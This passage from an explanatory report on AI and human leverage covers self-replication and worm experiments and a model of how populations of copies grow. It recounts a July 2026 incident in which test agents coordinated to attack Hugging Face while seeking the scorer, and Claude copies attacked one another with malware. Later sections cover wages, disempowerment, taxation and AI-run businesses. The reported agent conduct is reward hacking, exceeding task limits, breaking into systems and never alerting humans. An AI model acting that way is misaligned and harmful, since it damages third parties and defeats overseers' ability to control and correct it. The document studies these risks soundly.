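In 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole copying process with Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. The model made a working copy of itself in 70% of attempts. The researchers had given it direct access to a second computer, so it did not have to break in.

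Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether an agent could also break into the computer it copied a model to. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) describes more than 1,000 experiments. The agent had to gain control of a deliberately vulnerable computer, install a model on it and get that model to answer requests. The results below are for the same first target and exclude runs in which the model refused.

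| Model | Weights it copied | Working copies / runs without refusal | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 2 / 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 6 / 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 / 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 / 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 / 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 / 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 / 47 | 19% |
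| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 / 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 / 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 / 48 | 33% |

Because the developers of the Claude and GPT models keep the weights private, the researchers gave these models the weights of an open model to install instead of their own. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore measures how often it broke in and installed a model it was given, not whether it could have obtained its own weights. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and, counting those refusals, produced a working copy in about 15% of runs. But in nine months the rate for the Claude models rose from 6% to 81%, and the leading models of late 2026 are more capable than any in the table.

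The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a computer in Canada with a single prompt, and it spread to computers in the United States, Finland and India, each time launching a copy that carried on the work. This took 2 hours 41 minutes without human help. The run shows that such a chain can work, but in separate trials Qwen3.5-122B succeeded only 19% of the time against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third.

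Sceptics can point out that these conditions were permissive. The researchers gave each target suitable hardware, one easy weakness and no defences, and told the agent where to find it. On the open internet, few computers have graphics chips powerful enough to run these models, and an agent would have to find ones that it could also break into. Air and colleagues agree that this is probably the main bottleneck. Qwen3.5-122B's files total about 119 gigabytes, and a leading commercial model may need much more hardware.

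These limits are loosening for smaller models. Qwen3.6-27B ran on a single chip that costs $1–2 an hour to rent. In June 2026, a month after Palisade's results, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues reported a more demanding test in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They built a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to another, and used a small open-weight model to direct it. They ran it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines where they had planted common weaknesses. In a week it spread to about 20 machines on average, through as many as seven generations of copies.

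Many of the machines were too weak to run the model, so copies of the worm on those machines sent queries to a model on a stronger one. Weak hardware therefore rules out fewer targets than it seems to. But those copies did not include a working model, and defenders who cut off the stronger machines would leave them unable to plan. The researchers also built the worm to spread, so their experiment shows what a malicious person might release, which is a different danger from a system that decides to copy itself.

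The UK AI Security Institute had seen no AI system spontaneously try to copy itself by the time of its report. However, Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Zhang and others in which more than half of the models tried to replicate when the researchers put them under operational pressure and gave them control of a group of servers. They also note that OpenAI and Anthropic have both given self-replication a smaller role in their safety policies. It no longer determines whether OpenAI can release a model, and Anthropic has dropped it from the list of abilities that trigger stronger safeguards.

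### When a population of copies grows

An AI system that makes one copy has not escaped human control for good, since somebody may find the copy and delete it. A population grows only if its members add copies faster than people remove them. Crawley and Tanaka express this with an equation that biologists use for animals:

change in N per round = N(κq − μ)

N is the number of copies, and a round is the time one attempt takes. In each round, each copy succeeds with probability q, each success adds κ new copies on average, and a share μ of existing copies disappears through detection, shutdown or lack of money. If one attempt in three succeeds and each success adds one copy, the population grows by about 8% a round when defenders remove a quarter of the copies and shrinks by about 7% when they remove 40%.

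Speed gives the copies an early advantage. Palisade's agents needed 30 to 60 minutes for each copy, while Air and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that companies typically take ten days to detect an intruder. If every copy made one more each hour and nobody removed any, one copy would become about a thousand in ten hours. But that growth would require a thousand suitable machines within reach, which is hard to achieve with today's hardware.

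In this version of the model, whether the population grows doesn't depend on its size, but it can if the copies cooperate. Suppose ten copies working together have a 10% chance of doubling their number each round, while a thousand have a 50% chance because they can divide the search for a way in. If defenders remove 30% each round, the group of ten will tend to die out and the group of a thousand will tend to multiply, even though its copies are no cleverer. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

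If AI agents behave this way, a developer could test twenty of them and find no danger, even though twenty thousand would be dangerous. Crawley and Tanaka recommend testing larger and larger groups in controlled conditions. They call their model a toy theory and do not offer it as a forecast. It assumes that the copies never run short of hardware and are no easier to catch in a large population than in a small one. Both assumptions favour growth, and the second is doubtful. In early July 2026, for example, agents at OpenAI used an internal service so heavily that it broke down, which led to a security investigation.

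### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

That investigation missed some of what the agents had been doing. Within days of OpenAI's repairs, a new group of agents was attacking another company. On 26 August, OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and METR published its own, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days for the METR investigation.

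OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks in which an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without the internet. Some of the tasks were impossible. Late on 8 July, an agent assigned one of these found a place to leave messages that other agents could read, and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages.

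By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own commands on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. About 95% of the agents ran on one internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

The agents were trying to pass the test. They soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but a paper about ExploitGym led them to expect that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face. METR had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and 97 were classified as wanting information about the scorer or access to it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could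 have passed by submitting their flags on the first day.

In the same classification, 66 of the 100 also showed a broader interest in infrastructure or passwords that the group could share. This fits Hinton's point about subgoals, since these agents showed an interest in access before they had a specific use for it.

The agents divided the work among themselves. Some searched for weaknesses, some built shared tools and some coordinated. On 9 July, an agent with a large computing budget took over its predecessor's notes and began to organise hundreds of others. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of them to others. The agents adopted words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another's work. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, several began to sign their messages cryptographically.

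Some agents gave up their chance of passing. Recruiters looked for agents whose budgets had nearly run out and urged them to try experiments that would probably ruin their tasks but give the others useful information. One agent agreed even though it had most of its budget left, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

The agents' coordination was flawed. Agents ignored requests to pause and interfered with one another's work. One announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when nobody answered. A few refused to take part because the attack was unethical, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand joined the attack. Many had noted in their reasoning that it was outside their task. METR found only three to six agents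 that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

The attack lost momentum largely without human intervention. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks some outside process probably killed them but does not know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Other agents then got further into OpenAI's own network and had administrator access to a research cluster by 19 July. An alert that day led OpenAI to begin shutting down the tests. On 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, OpenAI connected it to the tests.

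OpenAI could have noticed sooner. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not understand how important this was. The company already had systems that monitor a model's written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have sent an alert more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

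### Whether copies are on the same side

OpenAI launched every copy that took part, so the incident is evidence about cooperation, not self-replication. The agents still depended on OpenAI's hardware, and the sudden loss of the coordinators on 12 July shows how much that dependence could matter. OpenAI did not use all the leverage it had, because it did not know there was anything to stop. Cotra, one of the METR investigators, has since based a takeover scenario on the incident.

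METR concludes that the group did things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. For example, an agent could set up a program that reported on the scorer after its own run had ended, which was useful only because other agents were there to read the report. But the group never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied, and METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. METR also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and it warns that they may have exaggerated how well the group worked together.

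Identical weights are only one possible reason for the cooperation. The agents had similar tasks and the same obstacle, so what helped one often helped the rest. OpenAI had also trained its models to work with other agents in some settings, and it believes this habit carried over. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol joined a group that mostly ran another model, so cooperation did not require exact copies, although both models came from the same company.

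Copies of a model can also attack each other. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an experiment in which Anthropic had three copies of one Claude model rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Within four hours, each had concluded that the others were deliberately blocking it, and they used self-replicating malware against one another.

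The three Claude copies had the same weights and fought because their instructions conflicted. Most of OpenAI's agents also had the same weights, and they cooperated because they were all trying to get a passing score. Karnofsky's assumption that copies would coordinate therefore does not always hold. It is most plausible if training has given every copy the same unintended aim and that aim outweighs each operator's instructions. The July agents partly fit this description. OpenAI found that training had rewarded cheating, and that cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. People might try to set AI systems against one another, but that would be harder if the systems all stood to gain from the same thing, such as avoiding a shutdown.

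## Economic power

Companies and governments treat people well partly because they need people to do ordinary work. Most AI copies do that work for whoever pays for the hardware, which could reduce the need for people and weaken their position even if no copies escape or conspire.

### What people can withhold

Ordinary people get economic leverage from their labour, their spending, their taxes and their property.

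| Source | How people use it | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | They strike, resign or refuse an order | AI systems do the work for less |
| Spending | They boycott a firm or buy from its competitor | People lose their incomes, or firms sell mostly to other firms |
| Taxes | They expect a say in return for paying | Governments raise most of their money from AI companies |
| Ownership | They dismiss managers, sell shares or refuse to invest | Owners cannot follow what managers do, or nobody enforces their rights |

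Most people spend and pay tax out of their wages, so someone who loses a job to an AI system also has less spending and tax to withhold as leverage. Ownership can survive the loss of a job; for example, a landlord still collects rent even if no one would hire him.

Labour has not always given people much leverage. In his lecture *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek says that for most of history land was scarce and workers were easy to replace. The Industrial Revolution made labour the scarce input. AI may reverse this if companies can produce more labour by buying more computers.

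### Comparative advantage and the wage cap

Economists often answer fears about automation with the theory of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as it is further ahead at some things than at others.

Suppose an AI copy with the right equipment can do 50 repairs or 100 reports an hour, while a human can do 2 repairs or 1 report.

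| | Repairs an hour | Reports an hour | Reports given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI copy | 50 | 100 | 2 |
| Human | 2 | 1 | ½ |

The human gives up half a report for each repair, while the copy gives up two, so the human should do the repairs even though the copy does them 25 times as fast. Suppose they trade one repair for one report. The human spends an hour on two repairs and receives two reports that would have taken him two hours. The copy spends 72 seconds on those reports and receives two repairs that would have taken it 144 seconds. Both save time, as they would at any rate between half a report and two reports per repair.

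That example has only one copy of the AI, whose time is scarce. Now suppose companies can run as many more copies as they want for R dollars an hour each. A copy does 50 repairs an hour, so each repair costs R/50, and nobody will pay a human more than that. The human does two repairs an hour, so he can earn at most R/25 an hour. Writing reports would earn him only R/100. If R is $250, including the equipment needed for repairs, he can earn up to $10 an hour, but if R is $10, the most he can earn is 40 cents.

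Measured in reports, he is still better off than before. When R is $10, a report costs 10 cents, so an hour's pay buys four reports, and he could have written only one in that time. But if food and rent cost him $20 a day and he works ten hours, he needs $2 an hour, which he can earn only if R is at least $50. Food and housing may not get cheaper along with reports, because both need land, and a company that wants the land for a data centre may outbid him. Trade can therefore continue, and each exchange can still help both sides, even when the wage is too low for anyone to live on.

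At the cap, the human gets two reports for each repair, the best rate in the range. But he has almost no leverage, because his employer barely depends on him in Emerson's sense. If he goes on strike, the employer can replace an hour of his work by running a copy for another 2 minutes and 24 seconds.

The cap holds only if copies do the job equally well, companies can get enough hardware and customers don't mind who does the work. If hardware is scarce, R rises and the human's maximum pay rises with it. A law requiring a licensed human to sign off repairs would remove the cap for that job while the law was in force.

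### What economic models say about wages

The R/25 cap is a simple case of a general result in *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025). Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale who also advises Anthropic, assumes that AI can eventually do all valuable work if it has enough compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Producing food and energy is probably bottleneck work, while crafts and live performance may be supplementary.

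Restrepo explains why humans would not keep any of the bottleneck work to themselves, although Ricardo's theory might suggest they would. If humans did all the repairs and AI wrote all the reports, the number of reports would grow with the supply of computers while the number of repairs stayed the same. A growing economy needs more of both, so companies would have AI do repairs as well. People could still work alongside it, but their pay would depend on how much compute they saved. In the example, an hour of human repairs saves 1/25 of an hour of a copy's time, and an hour of human report-writing saves 1/100, so the wage is R/25.

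In this model wages stay above zero, but the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, falls towards zero because compute keeps growing and the workforce does not. How soon this happens depends on how much compute it takes to replace a person. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second. Five billion people of working age would then perform at least 5 × 10^25 operations a second, while *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI compute at about 10^22. AI compute would have to grow 5,000-fold to reach that minimum, which would take about 12 years if it doubled every year. Karnofsky's lower figure of 10^14 operations a second for each human-level copy shortens this to under six years.

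Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn no less than before AI. If some of them moved to a zone without AI and worked as they used to, they would produce as much there as before. In a competitive economy, nobody can raise total output by moving workers around, so they must already be earning at least that much outside the zone. The argument fails if they also need land or energy, since they would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Restrepo thinks that AI would make these resources more plentiful and that people would earn more from the land they own, though this would help landowners more than tenants.

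*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* changes one of Restrepo's assumptions to account for tasks that come easily to people but take machines a great deal of computing, such as walking over rough ground and handling objects. If automating essential physical tasks stays expensive enough, people keep doing them and labour keeps a positive share of income. How long that might last depends on progress in robotics.

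In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how automation could make wages collapse. They rank the small tasks that make up human work by how much computing a machine needs to do each one, and assume that machines become able to do steadily harder tasks. Wages may rise forever if enough harder tasks always remain, but they collapse if human tasks have a maximum difficulty, because machines eventually reach it. Wages usually rise at first because automation makes the economy more productive, then fall as it replaces more workers. They can also fall before automation is complete, then recover if enough difficult tasks remain and companies build enough capital to make labour scarce again.

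The two models give different results for wages partly because they start from different economies. Restrepo's workers begin with no compute or other capital, so they have little to lose. Korinek and Suh's workers begin in an economy with plenty of machines that are useless without people, so their labour is valuable. They lose that advantage when the machines can run without them. Korinek and Suh's starting point is closer to today's economy.

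Society could also reserve some jobs for humans, such as priest and judge. In Korinek and Suh's model, enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even after full automation became possible. These jobs would last only while customers or voters still wanted humans to do them and had enough money or votes to insist on it.

Both models describe the long run. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the years to 2030 and compares each scenario with an economy without AI. A research institute at Anthropic published it in September.

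| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| Effect on jobs | Unemployment up 0.1 points | Cognitive employment down about 4% | Nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the labour share falls from 60% to 45%. Total income would be 32% higher than without AI, so workers as a group would earn almost exactly the same as without it (1.32 × 45 is 59.4). Owners of capital would earn about 80% more. Pay in cognitive jobs, such as management, sales and office work, would be 11.5% lower than without AI, and pay in other jobs would be 34% higher. The model leaves out politics and rapid progress in robotics, which would threaten those other jobs too. The researchers attach no probabilities to the scenarios.

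Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that the decline in labour's share accounted for 16% of the growth in real US wages between 1954 and 2019, because automation raised output by more than it reduced workers' share of it. They expect further automation to raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied. But workers can lose leverage even as their standard of living rises. Someone who earns twice as much but supplies a tenth as much of what the economy needs can buy more, but loses much of the power to disrupt the economy by going on strike.

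### Employment and the labour share in late 2026

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off well over a million people a month. Goldman also estimates that construction work linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend.

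These numbers could overstate or understate AI's effect on jobs. A company may blame AI for layoffs it would have made anyway to cut costs, while one that stops hiring graduates because AI does their work has no layoffs to report.

The labour share gives a clearer signal, but its decline could have several causes. Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 may be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to the International Business Times article *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This measure is lower than the usual 60% partly because it excludes what self-employed people earn from their work. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) calls a decline in the labour share the "surefire marker" that companies are adopting AI agents. But the share can also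 fall because rents rise or because companies with few competitors raise their prices. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites earlier research by Matthew Rognlie that traced much of the measured rise in capital's share to housing and such markups.

Weak effects so far do not rule out large ones soon. Korinek and colleagues point out that the data fit both their modest scenario and the early part of their extreme one, because the scenarios hardly diverge before 2027.

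### Gradual disempowerment

If wages did collapse, people could still try to protect themselves through politics and public opinion. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that these defences could weaken at the same time. They say large social systems serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and boycotting, and partly because the systems cannot function without people. They think the second reason matters more but is easy to overlook, because every society so far has depended on people.

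Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century. Companies therefore mostly employ people to make things that other people want. If AI did the work, less money would reach households, and companies would have less reason to make what households need. Competition would push even reluctant firms to automate. Few people would spend years training for a job that might soon disappear, which would give firms another reason to use AI.

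Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people remain comfortable, perhaps on dividends or a state income, while most of the economy serves purposes other than their own. In the absolute case, they struggle to get food, energy or land because AI-run businesses can outbid them.

**Culture.** Beliefs and customs have so far needed people to pass them on. Those that ruined the people who held them tended to disappear with those people, which limited how harmful a culture could become. If AI systems wrote and recommended most of what people read, and answered most of their questions, they could keep spreading an idea however much it harmed people. Human culture might still flourish on a small scale. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the Indigenous cultures of North America, which produce remarkable art but have little influence on the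 states around them.

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A king who starves his people loses revenue, and troops may refuse a general's order to fire on their neighbours. Automated tax offices, police forces and armies would remove these limits on rulers. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI systems to draft, explain and carry out laws.

Losses in one system can cause losses in another. A company that replaces its staff with AI can spend part of the savings on lobbying for weaker labour laws and on advertising that makes AI more acceptable. Both make it easier to replace more staff, which saves more money.

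Using one system to repair another can also backfire. If the government taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, people come to depend on the government just as the government stops depending on them. If the government then restricts AI-generated propaganda, it also gains control over what its critics can say. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, though they do not conclude that governments should do nothing.

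The connections are plausible, but the account does not establish how strong each one is. Its only chart shows wages rising and then collapsing. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, points out that the chart is based on one of several scenarios in Korinek and Suh's work, and that in another, workers keep their share of income, at least initially. Retired people are also a problem for the theory, because they do little paid work and receive large transfers from the state, yet politicians in rich democracies court them because they vote in large numbers. Economic usefulness is clearly not the only source of political power. But pensioners live among workers who love them, staff the government and expect to retire themselves, and a whole population of pensioners would have no human workers to protect them.

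### The intelligence curse

Some governments already depend little on their citizens' work. A rentier state gets most of its money from selling a resource such as oil, so it can manage without broad taxes or a skilled population. The "resource curse" is the tendency of such countries to do worse than expected given their natural wealth. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI could have a similar effect on powerful governments and companies everywhere.

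*The Intelligence Curse* argues that firms will first stop hiring junior staff and then lay people off at higher and higher levels, a process it calls "pyramid replacement". Profits would come increasingly from AI and the hardware that runs it. A government that taxes those profits would no longer get much back from spending on schools or hospitals, since a healthier and better-educated worker would add little revenue. Rulers and companies that still invested in ordinary people would do so at a cost. In an earlier post with the same title, Drago quotes Laine's summary of the result, in which society has less incentive to care about humans and existing powers become more effective and entrenched.

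Evidence from oil supports part of this. Nusrat Molla, a researcher at Princeton's Andlinger Center for Energy and the Environment, says that for each 1% of GDP a country earns from resources, its tax revenue tends to be 0.2 percentage points of GDP lower. A country that earned 30% of its GDP from oil would on average collect about six percentage points of GDP less in tax than one with no resource income. Molla also says that lower taxes give citizens less reason to demand accountability.

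However, oil states vary too much for the resource curse to be a law. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) wrongly lists Saudi Arabia and Oman alongside Venezuela as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Saudi and Omani rulers spend heavily on free healthcare and schooling for citizens but allow them little political power. Norway was already a democracy with capable institutions when it found oil in 1969. It saves much of the revenue in a public fund, and Norwegians still vote governments out of office.

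Norway's example is encouraging for countries that are already democratic when AI wealth arrives. It is less reassuring about whether good institutions would last, because Norway still taxes its workers and needs them as nurses, engineers and soldiers. Molla reports that many studies find resource wealth tends to degrade institutions over time. Oil states also need people to run their wells, ministries and police, and AI could replace those people.

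### Living on capital and taxing it

People who lost their wages could live on income from capital, and if AI makes the economy much richer, a small holding might be enough. Bales's distinction between power-to and power-over suggests that people could also lose economic share without losing wealth. If the economy grew a thousandfold while humans' share of it fell from 100% to 1%, people would have ten times as much as before and would lose only the ability to direct the other 99%. But even in a larger economy, two parties could not both use the same field or both have the final say on the same law.

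Human owners would also receive very unequal amounts. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, gives US figures for the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). It is 0.42 for incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and apparently well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth. The poorer half keep about half of their wealth in housing, which produces nothing an AI company needs.

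At present, the inequality that saving creates partly corrects itself. A second hammer is less useful than the first without another worker to use it, so when rich people save more, their returns fall and wages rise. Trammell argues that this correction stops if machines need no workers, and that those who start richest, save most and invest for the highest long-run growth then eventually own almost everything.

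He therefore recommends a high and progressive tax on capital. Full automation would help in one respect, since the government would no longer need to let people keep most of their income to encourage them to work. But investors could easily move a factory that needs no local workers. Suppose an investor holds equal amounts of capital in two countries, one raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment in the other. With a return of 5% a year, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after about ten years. With a return of 100%, this would take one year. Trammell concludes that the tax would need strong international coordination, just as low-tax countries were growing rich enough to resist it.

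Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, expect governments to lose their main sources of revenue one after another. When wages shrink, taxes on work raise little, but governments can tax what people buy instead. If AI systems later use most resources for purposes that involve no human customers, those taxes also raise little, and governments have to tax the AI systems' capital directly.

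In one model for finding the best tax rate, a single AI entity owns all capital. It spends part of what it produces on its own aims and reinvests the rest, and the government takes a fixed share of what it doesn't spend and gives it to people. A higher rate gives people more now but slows the growth that would fund later payments. In the simplest version, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year. If the capital would otherwise grow by 20% a year, this tax slows its growth to about 15%, and people's income from the tax doubles roughly every five years.

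That would be a comfortable life for people who owned nothing. But the model assumes the government can still collect the tax, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. If the AI entity owned everything and could refuse to pay, the best tax rate would not matter.

Taxing early can hurt workers. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht objects to Trammell's argument on the grounds that a labour share of exactly zero is a special case. As long as workers still contribute, they benefit from having more capital to work with, so a tax that discourages investment lowers their wages. *Token Taxes*, by contrast, argues that governments should tax AI output early, before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. Korinek and Lockwood offer a way to act early that largely avoids Albrecht's objection. A public fund could buy shares in AI companies now and pay everyone from the returns, which would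 rise if AI replaced workers and stay modest if it did not.

### What ownership is worth if AI runs the firms

A share gives its owner a claim on a company's profits and a vote on who runs it. Suppose a woman owns shares in a company that AI systems manage. If human judges and police still enforce her rights, she is in roughly the same position as most shareholders today, who don't understand the business either but rely on auditors, regulators and the right to sell.

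A human shareholder is less secure if AI systems also keep the share register, judge disputes and carry out the judgments. An AI manager could issue so many new shares that hers became worthless, and she could appeal only to other AI systems. Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital* makes a related criticism, that Trammell's essay implicitly assumes the world will go on supporting humans. Someone who expects to live on dividends for a century similarly assumes that whoever runs the economy will keep paying them.

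AI systems might have their own reasons to respect her shares. If they traded with one another under the same property law, cancelling human claims could make everyone's claims less secure. Some writers hope to strengthen this incentive by giving AI systems legal rights. But people have often strictly enforced property law among themselves while ignoring the claims of outsiders. The United States enforced contracts between settlers while breaking many of its land treaties with Native American nations.

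Trammell does not think democracy has to end when labour loses its value. He points out that real power can rest on being able to destroy things as well as on being needed to produce them, and that many people may be able to destroy things even if few are needed for production. Their leverage would then come from threatening damage rather than from their work, and whether they could use it depends on who controls weapons and machinery.

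### Money without legal personhood

Companies have legal personhood, which lets them own property, sign contracts and sue in their own name. AI systems don't have it, but they can still control money they don't own, as an employee with a company card does. The owner of the money can open an account and give an AI agent the password. An agent can also hold the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet, and the network will process its payments regardless of who owns the money.

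A company can serve as the legal shell for an AI agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes such companies, called "A-corps", to hold agents' assets and make clear who is liable for what the agents do. It answers the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment by arguing that the profits from automation have to go somewhere, and that a human owner has no reason to let the company's assets serve an AI system's private aims. The owner's self-interest is a safeguard only if the owner notices how the assets are being used. If the owner loses interest, the agent could go on earning fees, paying for its servers and hiring contractors. Kulveit and colleagues mention AI systems that "effectively own themselves", and this arrangement would come close to that without any change in the law.

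The San Francisco company Andon Labs has been testing how well AI agents do with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes its latest trial, which began on 30 November. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. Each business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, email and a browser. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89 per business, and made no sales.

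Few people could make a new business profitable in just over three days either, especially if they couldn't contact strangers to make sales. So the trial is weak evidence about what agents could do in a year. It does show that it is already easy to give an agent control of money, but the agents were not yet good at making more. Karnofsky's copies need to make money before they can pay for more hardware.

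Longer trials have also gone badly. In April 2026, Andon Labs gave a Gemini agent called Mona $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by mid-May the café had taken $5,700 in sales and Mona had spent more than $16,000, part of it on set-up. Mona arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor tables. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon's Hanna Petersson thought Mona had forgotten its earlier orders once they were no longer in the text it could process. Three days later, PYMNTS published an article with the opposite verdict in its headline, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), but strong sales would not make a café profitable if its manager kept buying things it didn't need.

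Andon also opened a shop in San Francisco that month, with a Claude agent, Luna, as manager. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarises a September report that found no customers and heavy losses. It also describes an earlier vending machine that Andon helped set up, which went bankrupt after journalists persuaded the AI running it to give away its stock. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to advertise Andon.

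Luna's best-known decision was to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written, and somebody had to remind it first. According to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026), Luna gave repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, which humans reviewed and carried out. They could have refused, and for now they can check Luna's reasoning against a simple record of the worker's arrival times.

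## Electricity, hardware and force

Andon's agents could pay bills and hire staff, but they still needed people to make the coffee. People also build, power and repair the computers that AI systems run on, and could destroy those computers if they had to. This may be the strongest leverage humans have. An AI system stops when its chips lose power, even if it has no regard for anyone's rights, so this leverage doesn't depend on humans being cleverer than AI, earning a wage or winning in court.

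### The supply chain

To produce AI chips, miners dig out very pure quartz, factories make thin discs of silicon, and lithography machines use light to print circuits on the discs. Other plants package the chips with fast memory. Builders then put up a data centre, an electricity company connects it, and technicians replace the parts that fail.

TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, dominates the most difficult step. It makes over 90% of the most advanced chips used in AI, according to DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026). Tung's *Taiwan at the Core* (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the whole foundry market, the business of making chips to other companies' designs, at over 78%. Other bottlenecks include gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, memory and chip packaging, according to *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) by the International Energy Agency (IEA).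 The IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was about 1.7% of the world's total of 28,600 terawatt-hours, given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. Much of the data centres' electricity ran ordinary computing, but consumption by AI-focused data centres rose 50% that year. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports the agency's November 2026 projection that data centres would use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030.

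People could withhold any of these supplies, but some would take much longer than others to have an effect.

| What AI needs | Who provides it | How soon its loss would stop AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Grid operators and power-station staff | When batteries and generators run out |
| Cooling | Data-centre staff | Within minutes |
| Repairs | Technicians | Gradually, as parts fail |
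| New chips | TSMC and its suppliers | Over years, because existing chips would keep running |

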